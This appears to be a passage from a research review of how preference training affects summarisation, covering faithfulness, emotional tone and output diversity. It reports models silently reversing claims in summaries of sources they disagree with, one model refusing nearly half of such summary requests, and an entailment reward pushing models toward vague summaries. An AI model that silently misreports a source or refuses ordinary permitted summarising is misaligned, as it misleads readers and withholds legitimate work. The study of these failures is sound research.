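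On safety topics, Tülu 3 70B silently inverted the claims in 6.2% of its summaries of opposing documents before DPO and 46.9% afterwards, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. These figures, from Zahraei and colleagues, fit the explanation that DPO mostly made an existing failure more common. This is simpler than their own conclusion, that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have revealed the change. The instruction-tuned model already inverted these claims more often than it hedged, and it never used disclaimers. Inversions made up 68% of its unfaithful summaries before DPO and 74% afterwards.

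The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. These figures come from runs that began with "You are a helpful assistant." Without that line, silent inversions rose from 3.9% to 27.2%, and the DPO model more often inserted an open judgement such as "falsely" instead. Asking the instruction-tuned models to reason first made them much less faithful, so DPO changed less. When Tülu 3 70B reasoned first without the opening line, its gap was 17.6 points before DPO and 17.4 after.

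None of these figures includes a base model. To compare one, Zahraei and colleagues sampled 128 summaries per document from the final Olmo 3 7B and had earlier checkpoints score them. The score for summary $y$ of document $x$ is

$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y)\big]$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the summary. It measures how much more probable the document makes each token of the summary. They then counted how often a faithful summary scored higher than an unfaithful one of the same document.

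Every checkpoint favoured faithful summaries more than half the time. The base model did so more often than the final model on safety topics, where the rate dipped sharply at DPO, but less often on the other topics. This is evidence that the loss is specific to certain content, though it covers only summaries that the final model tends to write. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that post-training in the same model family improved the other kind of faithfulness, the match between a model's explanations and its behaviour.

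### How much the safety data explains

Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid repeating slurs and stereotypes. Zahraei and colleagues argue that this training is a main cause of unfaithfulness on safety topics. To test this, they trained models from Llama 3.1 8B on the Tülu 3 data, with and without the safety examples. They used a language model to identify the safety examples and replaced them with random repeats of the remaining ones to keep the dataset the same size.

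| FaithGap | After instruction tuning, full → filtered data | After DPO, full → filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety topics | 17.1 → 14.9 | 40.4 → 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 10.0 → 10.3 | 20.8 → 25.0 |
| Contested questions | 0.2 → −0.5 | −0.9 → 0.2 |
| All topics | 9.7 → 8.7 | 21.8 → 20.2 |

Removing the safety examples narrowed the gap on safety topics by 7.5 points after DPO. The overall gap fell by only 1.6 points because the gap on facts and mathematics widened, and this small overall change could be due to chance.

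The experiment suggests that safety data plays a smaller role than "primary driver" implies. DPO widened the gap on safety topics by 23.3 points with the full data and by 18.0 points without the safety examples. Those examples therefore account for less than a quarter of the widening, even on the topics where they should matter most. Removing them also cut the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, so the filter clearly changed the training.

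Another possible cause is the filter's instruction to keep responses that corrected facts or disagreed with the user, as long as the purpose was not moderation. A model could learn from such examples to replace false statements with true ones. This is useful when a user makes a mistake, but it produces an inversion when the false statement is in a document to be summarised. It would also explain why DPO widened the gap on mathematics, where safety is not at issue.

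### What the preference data rewards

Zahraei and colleagues propose that DPO pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable sources as the worse response, under a "harmless and helpful" criterion, but they do not count such pairs in the training data. The recipe for the related OLMo 2 models, which its developers adapted from Tülu 3, has no separate harmlessness score. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and one of the others became the rejected one. A judge scoring truthfulness could mark down a summary for repeating a false claim, even if it correctly attributes the claim to a study. This is a plausible source of the problem, but nobody has yet checked how often it happened.

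The Tülu 3 project also released a reward model, whose scores give indirect evidence of the preferences. Zahraei and colleagues used fixed templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful response to each opposing document, in two formats, and scored both responses with the reward model. The faithful response scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics. They conclude that the signal in favour of faithfulness is weakest where models are least faithful.

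A finer breakdown does not support this. The table combines their categories and adds the share of opposing documents that two Tülu 3 models summarised faithfully.

| Topic | Reward model prefers faithful response | Tülu 3 8B faithful, after RLVR | Tülu 3 70B faithful, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 23% | 67% | 56% |
| Health and science misinformation | 59% | 57% | 46% |
| Social stereotypes | 86% | 50% | 33% |
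| Mathematics | 93% | 86% | 81% |
| Contested questions | 97% | 93% | 94% |

Both models were least faithful about stereotypes, even though the reward model favoured faithful responses fairly strongly there. They were more faithful on plain facts, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth, but the reward model usually scored the unfaithful response higher on these. Something besides the preferences captured by this reward model must affect the models' faithfulness.

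The templates may also overstate how much the reward model favours faithfulness. When Zahraei and colleagues paired real model outputs instead, the average score on safety topics was slightly higher for the unfaithful ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. They explain that real corrections are fluent and well organised, while the templated ones are crude. They reasonably treat the templates as the better-controlled test, but preference data consists of real outputs. A reward model that favours faithfulness only when the alternative is badly written would do little to prevent unfaithfulness in training.

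### Rebuilding the preference pairs

Zahraei and colleagues also reran DPO on the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B with 1,119 new pairs, each with a faithful summary of an opposing document as the preferred response and an unfaithful one as the rejected response. The resulting model had a FaithGap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model under the same prompt.

Nearly all of the improvement was on safety topics, where the share of faithful summaries of opposing documents rose from 55% to 85%. On facts and mathematics, the share stayed at about 82%.

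DPO on the rebuilt pairs did not make the model more faithful than it was before any DPO. With this prompt, the instruction-tuned model started with a gap of only 6.3 points and summarised 88.4% of opposing documents faithfully, compared with 86.7% after DPO on the rebuilt pairs. The new pairs did avoid most of the damage that ordinary DPO caused, which shows that the choice of pairs matters a great deal. This is in line with other work that rewards faithfulness directly. Zahraei and colleagues did not test the retrained model's safety or general ability, so it is unknown whether the change harmed either.

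An experiment on a different model, Gemma 3 27B, suggests that the unfaithful summaries do not come from misreading. The model's internal activity differed between opposing and confirming documents mostly along a single direction. Removing the activity along that direction made 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries faithful and one of 18 faithful summaries unfaithful. This is evidence that the model can report such claims, but the method has not been tested as a remedy, since the 30 cases were hand-picked and a second scoring method found a lower success rate.

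### Real health posts

The test documents are unusual because they present false claims in the confident language of a research announcement. Zahraei and colleagues therefore gave seven finished models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, averaging 38 words. When asked directly for a summary, the models wrote an unfaithful one for between 37% and 46% of the posts.

Silent inversion almost disappeared on the informal posts, with two cases in 4,592 responses. The seven models tested on them did not include the Tülu models with the highest inversion rates, but the drop is also large within a single model. Llama 3.1 70B inverted 25% of the opposing documents on safety topics and 0.3% of the posts. Models hedged instead, in 23% to 34% of direct summaries. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that informal posts assert their claims less forcefully, so models soften them rather than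 reverse them. The high inversion rates are not reliable estimates for everyday use.

The hedging figures are also hard to interpret. The scoring rules count "claims" and "according to the document" as hedging, because if a research report says "confirmed", a summary should keep that word. But for an anonymous post, "the writer claims" may be accurate. The posts aren't paired with accurate ones, so we can't tell how often the models would have used the same words for correct health advice. Zahraei and colleagues call the rates a lower bound on the problem, but without that comparison, the rates could equally be too high.

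### Harmful claims and open disagreement

A model can have good reason not to repeat a claim as written. A parent who asks for a summary of the stomach-sleeping report might act on it, and a sentence saying that a large study confirmed the advice could contribute to an infant's death. The report is also fabricated, so a model that doubts it is correct.

Zahraei and colleagues reply that a model can disagree openly. Their measure counts a summary with a separate disclaimer as faithful, and they apply it only to requests for what a source says. Someone who asks whether to drink bleach should still get a warning, not a neutral account of a document that recommends it. This answers the objection well when a model silently reverses what a source says. A parent who read the reversed summary would get the right advice but would also think the original report was reliable. A moderator who used summaries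 to look for dangerous posts would miss any post whose summary had been reversed.

The measure works less well for other kinds of response. "A study confirmed this. However, the correct value is different" counts as unfaithful, while the same content with the correction in a bracketed note counts as faithful. Refusals also count as unfaithful, although readers would not mistake them for summaries. A bracketed note is the only form of disagreement that counts as faithful, and the prompt left little room for one because it asked for a single sentence.

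These choices can give similar scores to models that behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a FaithGap of 32.3 points, close to the 31.2 of Tülu 3 70B after DPO. On safety topics, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of opposing documents and inverted 1.3%, while Tülu refused none and inverted 46.9%. The FaithGap is a good signal that a model treats some claims differently, but judging how much the model would mislead a reader requires the breakdown by type.

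Telling a model to be faithful can also remove its disclaimers. A prompt that forbade adding any knowledge, opinion or judgement raised the DPO-trained Tülu 3 70B's faithfulness on opposing documents from 65.5% to 77.2%, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness on stereotypes from 86.9% to 60.6%. Without the prompt, Gemma had often reported the claim and added a note disagreeing with it, which the prompt forbade.

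### Loss of emotional tone

A summary can keep every claim and still misrepresent how strongly the writer felt. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of emotion after PPO and DPO. An instruction-tuned model might call a situation "deeply concerning" where the preference-trained version states only the facts.

They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles, keeping only texts with a clearly positive or negative tone. A classifier scored the sentiment of each summary. Their main measure is the variance of these scores across the dataset, which falls as summaries become more uniformly neutral. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

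| Training | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance | Change from instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Krasitskii and colleagues summarise the loss as 30–40% for PPO and 25–30% for DPO, but the range for PPO is much wider. Lower variance alone would not prove that the summaries were less faithful, because the instruction-tuned model might have exaggerated. However, they also compared the sentiment of the summaries with that of their sources. The difference, which is 0 when the two distributions match, rose from 0.082 after instruction tuning to 0.145 after PPO. Three people who rated 50 pairs of summaries also found them more neutral after PPO, with the average score falling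 from 3.4 to 2.1.

The results for eight languages are less convincing. Krasitskii and colleagues report that Finnish and Hungarian summaries lost the most emotion, but the variances for those languages, 0.163 and 0.175, are higher than the 0.121 for English. An earlier version, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), compares summaries with their sources and finds drops of 25% in English and 38% in Hungarian. That comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, since any short summary may lose some emotion, and the texts in the other languages were machine translations.

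### Whether the KL penalty is the cause

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of tone, mainly because variance fell as they raised $\beta$. A stronger penalty should have the opposite effect, keeping variance closer to the instruction-tuned reference's 0.210, because it holds the model near that reference.

The exact solution of the penalised objective gives the same prediction. If an emotional and a neutral summary start out equally likely and the neutral one scores 0.1 points higher, the emotional one's share falls to 12% at $\beta = 0.05$, but only to 38% at $\beta = 0.2$. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows more generally that no model with the same average reward is closer to the reference than this solution. When PPO starts, the trained model and the reference are identical and the penalty is already at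 its minimum, so something other than the penalty must cause the first shift away from emotional language.

Other experiments have found the expected effect. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), higher KL coefficients kept language models closer to where they started. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a stronger KL penalty made outputs more diverse.

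Unstable training could explain the reversed result. In *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF reached an average reward of −1.85 with a penalty coefficient of 0.2 but only −2.86 with no penalty, because training was unstable at low coefficients. The weakly penalised summarisers might have kept more of their original tone because they also failed to learn what the reward model favoured. The reward and KL divergence for each setting would help to settle this, but Krasitskii and colleagues do not report them. They also did not train a model without the penalty.

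Their second argument is that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression of emotional words. They split each training update into the parts due to the reward, the penalty and PPO's limit on step size, then estimated whether each part raised or lowered the probability of those words. The 82% is the share of the penalty's own effect that was negative. The same share was 75% for the step limit and 58% for the reward, so these numbers do not divide the total suppression among the three causes. The earlier version does divide it, attributing 62% to the penalty and 28% to the reward. Even a correct division could mislead, because the penalty lowers the probability of words that training has made more likely than they were in the reference model, which limits a gain in emotional language but does not by itself create a loss.

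Changing the penalty gives better evidence. When Krasitskii and colleagues weakened it by 30% for emotional words only, sentiment variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158, and it reached 0.167 when they weakened the penalty by half. Human raters also found the summaries more expressive. The penalty therefore seems to affect tone in their setup, though it is unclear from these runs why a stronger penalty would move a model further from its reference. They acknowledge that the reward model may also contribute. Using it to score pairs of summaries that differ only in emotional wording would test that directly.

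## Experiments on the diversity of outputs

Preference training can make a model's summaries more similar in wording and content, and more neutral in tone. Researchers usually measure this loss of variety by sampling many outputs for the same prompt.

### Performance and variety in early RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared summaries from Meta's LLaMA 7B after supervised training, after RLHF, and with best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. They used the Reddit data from Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written references on Reddit posts and on CNN/DailyMail articles, a kind of text that the models had not trained on.

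Best-of-16 did best on both kinds of text, followed by RLHF and then the supervised model. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF beat the supervised model on unfamiliar texts because it was already better on familiar ones. In a separate test on general instructions, however, RLHF held up better than supervised training when the requests had several linked steps.

The RLHF model's advantage on news also depends on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's 8% of the time, while human raters preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. The human ratings don't support the difference GPT-4 found, but the sample is too small to show that the two models were equally good.

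To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. The RLHF model's summaries of a given text were much more alike than the supervised model's, in both n-grams and embeddings. The entailment-based score, which rises when outputs contradict each other, did not differ meaningfully between the two models.

They also compared summaries of different texts to see whether RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the input, and found that it does, but only slightly. Best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's on the same two scores, even though best-of-16 used the same reward model as RLHF. Something about training against the reward model must therefore contribute to the narrowing.

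When Kirk and colleagues raised the coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1, the summaries became less varied and generally worse. In theory, a strong penalty should have kept the model close to the more varied supervised model, so these runs probably fell short of their target. Krasitskii and colleagues later found a similar reversal of the expected effect for emotional tone.

Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model's diversity, so their results show how much diversity RLHF removed but not how much supervised training had already removed.

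### Diversity at each stage of Olmo 3

Researchers studying other tasks attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that supervised and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-word predictions and of whole outputs. Other work attributed the loss to DPO in storytelling and to instruction tuning in reasoning. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues pointed out that these studies had not separated the effects of the training method from those of the training data.

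Karouzos and colleagues used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which its developers had trained along three lines from one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR, while the six RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, removed any written reasoning, and compared the final answers.

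The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, remained after each stage. The RL-Zero figures are averages over the six models.

| Task | Think: instruction tuning → DPO → RLVR | Instruct: instruction tuning → DPO → RLVR | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 48% → 45% → 46% | 76% → 57% → 59% | 93% |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 30% → 21% → 33% | 80% → 27% → 26% | 71% |
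| XSum summaries | 20% → 14% → 20% | 63% → 18% → 18% | 94% |
| Story writing | 44% → 38% → 37% | 51% → 42% → 37% | 100% |
| Average of 15 tasks | 38% → 34% → 38% | 62% → 39% → 34% | 93% |

On average, instruction tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. DPO removed another 4 percentage points in Think and 23 in Instruct. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity.

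RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to variety, because most of these models had not changed much in other ways either. They correctly answered between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A version trained for longer on code did improve. It solved about two-thirds of the programming problems in HumanEval, far more than the base model, and its outputs as a whole were slightly more varied. However, its correct programs were less varied, with an embedding distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12 for the base model.

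### The training data as a cause

Instruction tuning and DPO each had different effects in the Think and Instruct lines, so the method alone probably doesn't determine the loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the instruction data. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct data came from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's models. Imitating two similar models should narrow the range of a model's answers.

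They also argue that DPO removed little diversity from the Think model because little was left. The lower starting level explains only part of the difference, since DPO removed about 11% of the remaining diversity in Think and 37% in Instruct. The two model lines also used different preference pairs.

The comparison is confounded because instruction tuning for the Instruct line started from the instruction-tuned Think model instead of the base model. The Instruct model's 38% loss is the net result of two rounds of training. The first cut diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the second raised it to 62%. This is good evidence that broader data can restore some variety to a narrowed model, but it doesn't show how much variety a base model would lose if it were trained on the Instruct data alone. The datasets also differ in more than their number of sources, since the Instruct data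 leaves out the reasoning and adds examples of calling software functions. A cleaner test would keep the prompts and the amount of data fixed and change only how many models wrote the responses.

An earlier study by the same group also suggests that the training data matter. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, adapted summarization models from Reddit posts to CNN/DailyMail articles, assuming that no human preferences were available for the articles. In the most successful approach, pseudo-labelling, a larger model summarized the articles, and the training data marked its summaries as better than the original references. As judged by GPT-5-nano, Llama 3.1 8B beat the references 83% of the time after training to imitate the larger model's summaries, 55% after training on the news references and 36% after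 training on Reddit summaries.

Pseudo-labelling also caused mode collapse. The choice of data often affected performance more than the choice among DPO, PPO and three other preference-training methods. A developer who adapts a summariser by copying a stronger model may therefore get summaries that are better on average but less varied, even without reinforcement learning.

### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives

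A model can lose diversity by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model gives 16 answers to a mathematics problem, eight of them correct and eight wrong in different ways. If training makes all 16 correct, the answers become more alike, but the lost variety had no value.

To separate this effect from a narrowing among good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance twice on tasks with checkable answers, first over all outputs ($D_a$) and then over the correct ones alone ($D_c$). The share of the loss that remains when errors are excluded is

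$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

The table shows the results for the base model and the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, and MBPP is a set of short Python exercises.

| Task | All outputs, base → Instruct | Correct outputs, base → Instruct | Share of loss among correct outputs |
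|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval had come from programs that failed, while nearly all the loss on IFEval was a narrowing among responses that followed the instruction. In their discussion, Karouzos and colleagues give lower shares for this kind of narrowing, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure looks like a slip, because by their own scores, 38% is the share of the loss that came from removing errors.

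These shares are approximate. A prompt contributes to $D_c$ only if at least two of its 16 outputs are correct, so the base model's score covers only the problems it could solve, while the tuned model's score also covers harder ones. Some HumanEval and IFEval material also overlapped with the training data, although the overlap was negligible for the summarisation tasks.

Repeated sampling is less useful when a model's correct answers become less varied. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers, a common technique, raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had less room to improve, but its answers were also nearly identical, so the extra samples added little information. On HumanEval, the final Think model solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (88% against 81%), but fewer with 16 (96% against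 98%).

### Better stories, but fewer kinds

In creative writing, no program can mark an output as correct, and users often want variety. The base model's 16 outputs for each story prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9, equivalent to about seven distinct stories, while the final Think and Instruct models each scored 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1 mini chose the final models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

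Both results can be right, because a judge who compares two stories at a time can't see that a model keeps repeating the same ideas across many stories. A tuned model is the better choice for someone who wants one finished story, but someone collecting premises for an anthology might get more from the base model if they are willing to discard a lot of poor writing. RL-Zero kept all of the base model's variety here but won only about half of its comparisons with the base model, which is to be expected because its training never rewarded good stories.

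Karouzos and colleagues also cite *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, a 2025 paper by West and Potts, as evidence that base models produce more diverse outputs. But diversity scores don't measure how many of the outputs are usable.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, addressed this by counting only outputs that met a quality standard. They gave Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, at different stages of post-training, 108 open-ended programming tasks and asked for 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something each time. Two valid programs counted as different if they returned different results. In its simplest form, their measure of *effective semantic diversity* is

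$$\frac{\text{number of different valid outputs}}{\text{number of outputs sampled}}$$

By this standard, tuned models were more diverse than base models. Reinforcement learning also beat instruction tuning by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations. DPO's advantage over instruction tuning was only 0.4 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. On 100 creative-writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity, preference-tuned models again came out ahead. Without the adjustment for quality, they came out well behind on both kinds of task.

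An invented example shows how these findings are compatible with those from Olmo 3. Suppose a base model is asked 16 times to summarise the Norbeck article. It writes four usable summaries, each selecting different facts, and 12 varied continuations of the story. A tuned model writes 16 usable summaries, but with only six different selections of facts among them.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
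|---|---|---|
| Different outputs of any kind | 16 | 6 |
| Different usable summaries | 4 | 6 |
| Share of usable summaries that differ | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 |

The base model is more diverse by the first and third measures, and the tuned model by the second. Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in generated programs. The valid programs from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from instruction-tuned models, but preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs in total because many more of their programs were valid.

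Their definition of quality is lenient, however. A program could pass by running without errors, even if it did nothing useful. This is like checking that a summary reads like a summary without checking whether it is faithful. The pairwise version of their measure, which they used for the main comparisons, also counts two programs as different if one is valid and the other isn't. As defined, it would give a score of about 0.5 to a model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken code otherwise. The creative-writing measure doesn't have this problem, because it multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of both.

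### Restoring variety

Broader instruction data gave the largest recovery in the Olmo 3 experiments, raising average diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, but DPO and RLVR then reduced it to 34%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that better data can delay the loss of diversity but may not change the final level, and that developers probably need to change the training objective too.

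RLVR without a KL penalty restored some diversity in the Think line, though only 4 percentage points on average and 11 on CNN/DailyMail. It reduced diversity in the Instruct line, so removing the penalty does not reliably restore diversity.

Users can also try to recover variety without retraining. Karouzos and colleagues turned off the Think models' written reasoning. By their own scores, this restored some diversity in summarisation, although they concluded that it never did. On CNN/DailyMail, embedding distance in the final Think model rose from 0.091 to 0.220, recovering 69% of what post-training had removed. The recovery was 84% for Reddit posts and 21% for XSum. But the summaries became much worse, and their win rate against the CNN/DailyMail references fell from 98% to 50%. At least some of the recovered variety probably came from summaries that failed in different ways.

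Sampling settings affected diversity less than training did. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model had an average embedding distance of 0.32 at the temperature they used for the comparison, and 0.37 at its recommended settings, which include a higher temperature (which makes unlikely words more likely). Both figures are far above the final models' 0.11 and 0.12. They did not repeat the test on tuned models, but they cite other work that found temperature could not restore variety lost in training.

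Several groups have proposed changes to the training itself. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) takes a game-theoretic approach to instruction tuning. For preference training, *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work that replaced the KL penalty with other measures of distance. This increased diversity but made the models match human preferences less well, by an amount that depended on the measure. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) adds diversity to the goal of reinforcement learning, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) pursues both diversity and quality with "mode-conditioned" reinforcement learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats the loss of diversity as a result of training for too long. If that is the main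 cause, stopping earlier might be enough, but the Olmo 3 evidence for this explanation is weak because the outputs of the RL-Zero model trained for longer on mathematics were about as varied as those of the shorter-trained one.

Directly rewarding variety in summarisation risks encouraging a model to invent details, because that is an easy way to make a summary different. If nine summaries of the Norbeck article report the closure accurately and a tenth invents complaints from residents, the tenth is the most original. A reward for originality would favour it unless training first ruled out unfaithful summaries, and the detectors that could do so still miss many errors.

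Varying the prompt may be a safer way to get different outputs. A reader could ask for one summary of the Norbeck article for bus passengers and another for taxpayers, and both could be faithful. This works only if the model still responds to such requests. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026) covers both the loss of this ability, which it calls a loss of "in-context steerability", and the tendency of tuned models to converge on a default answer. The sampling experiments cannot distinguish the two because they repeat one prompt. A model that always gives the same summary might or might not be able to write a very different one on request.

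### When variety matters in a summary

A reader usually needs only one good summary of an article, and Kirk and colleagues accept that diversity matters less in summarisation than in a chatbot. The Olmo 3 results for CNN/DailyMail suggest that much of the loss of diversity is harmless or even welcome. The table gives Karouzos and colleagues' scores at each stage. The contradiction score is the entailment-based one, where a value above 1 means net contradiction.

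| Model | Embedding distance | Contradiction score | Win rate against references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.279 | 1.04 | 48% |
| Instruct, after instruction tuning | 0.223 | 0.71 | 20% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.075 | 0.84 | 95% |
| Instruct, after RLVR | 0.072 | 0.79 | 95% |
| Think, after instruction tuning | 0.083 | 0.93 | 97% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.059 | 0.93 | 92% |
| Think, after RLVR | 0.091 | 0.90 | 98% |

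Two summaries that contradict each other can't both be faithful, so a lower contradiction score suggests better faithfulness. All the tuned models scored lower than the base model here and on XSum. The drop is only indirect evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake without contradicting itself. The method also compares sentences by position, so it can miss a conflict between the first sentence of one summary and the last sentence of another.

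On CNN/DailyMail, DPO removed two-thirds of the remaining variety in the Instruct line while the win rate against the references rose from 20% to 95%. That loss of variety seems worthwhile, although the references are a weak standard. But better summaries aren't always more alike. On Reddit posts, the final Instruct model kept more variety than the final Think model and also beat the references more often (78% compared with 38%).

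Less variety is a problem when a source supports several good summaries and many people rely on the same model. A one-sentence summary of the Norbeck article could mention the cost of the repairs, the bus diversion or the bridge's age, but not all three. If a model always leaves out the diversion, every bus passenger who reads its summary misses that useful fact. If different people wrote the summaries, at least one would probably mention it.

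Low diversity does more harm when the model is wrong. For example, two models might each write unfaithful summaries 10% of the time. The first makes its mistakes at random, so any article has a 10% chance of a bad summary on each attempt. The second always misreports the same 10% of articles. With four samples per article and a perfect checker, the first model would fail to produce a faithful summary for only one article in 10,000 ($0.1^4$), while the second would still fail on one in ten. Sampling again would also expose the first model's mistakes, because its summaries would be inconsistent, but the second model would make the same mistake each time.

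Karouzos and colleagues found this problem on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers lowered the final Think model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. The silent inversions that Zahraei and colleagues found after DPO could be equally persistent in summaries if a model reverses the same objectionable claim on every attempt. This repeated error would look like consistency in a diversity score, so the score is useful only if the summaries are also checked against their source.

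## Experiments that train directly for faithfulness

Preference training may make outputs less faithful because raters and reward models often overlook unsupported claims. If so, the same kind of training should make outputs more faithful when the reward depends on accuracy. Zahraei and colleagues' results with rebuilt preference pairs gave some support for this, and several groups have tested it more directly.

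### Entailment as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment classifier in place of a reward model trained on human preferences. They first fine-tuned Google's T5 models to imitate XSum's reference summaries, then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

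The first term is the log of the classifier's probability that article $x$ supports summary $y$. The second is a KL penalty measured against the supervised model. Dividing the objective by $1-\alpha$ gives the earlier penalised objective with $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so the ideal trained model multiplies each summary's original probability by $P^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. This factor is $P^9$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $P^4$ at $\alpha = 0.2$. If the classifier gives one summary a 90% chance of being supported and another 50%, training should multiply the odds in favour of the first by about 198 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10 at $\alpha = 0.2$.

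The table gives results for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters. Three people judged each summary for 100 articles and answered "no" if they found even a slight fault. "Filtered" means supervised training only on summaries that the classifier labeled as supported.

| Training | Supported, by classifier | Supported, by people | Salient, by people | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
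| Supervised | 64% | 27% | 62% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered | 75% | 31% | 61% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83% | 39% | 71% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 95% | 57% | 78% | 17.7 |

The classifier supplied both the reward and the scores in the first column, and it gave much higher scores than people did. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the gain was about the same by either measure (31 and 29 points). The classifier overstated the smaller gains, with 19 points at $\alpha = 0.2$ compared with 12 from people, and 11 points for filtering compared with 4.

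The reward could not detect many of the remaining errors. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected at $\alpha = 0.1$, 28 contained small additions such as names, numbers and job titles, and the classifier had passed most of these. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier sometimes relies on facts learned in training instead of the article, and therefore accepts true details that the article never mentions.

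An entailment reward also encourages short, vague summaries, because it has no term for coverage. "Norbeck will repair a bridge" could score as well as summary A. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. The model had dropped a detail, such as a time or place, in 27 of them and substituted a broader description in 13. The smallest T5, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the references.

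Copying increased less. The share of summary words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75% in the largest model at $\alpha = 0.1$, but the copied passages stayed short. Raters also found its shorter summaries more salient, so the model does not seem to have become more faithful by leaving out the main point.

The same group compared its method with RLHF on Reddit posts, using the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released. A classifier labeled 94.6% of the RLHF summaries as supported, against 94.1% for a supervised T5 and 99.4% for T5 after entailment training. The RLHF summaries were a third longer than the supervised ones, which left more room for unsupported claims. The systems started from different models, so the comparison is only weak evidence about RLHF, but it shows no loss of faithfulness on this task.

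### Correcting the preference pairs

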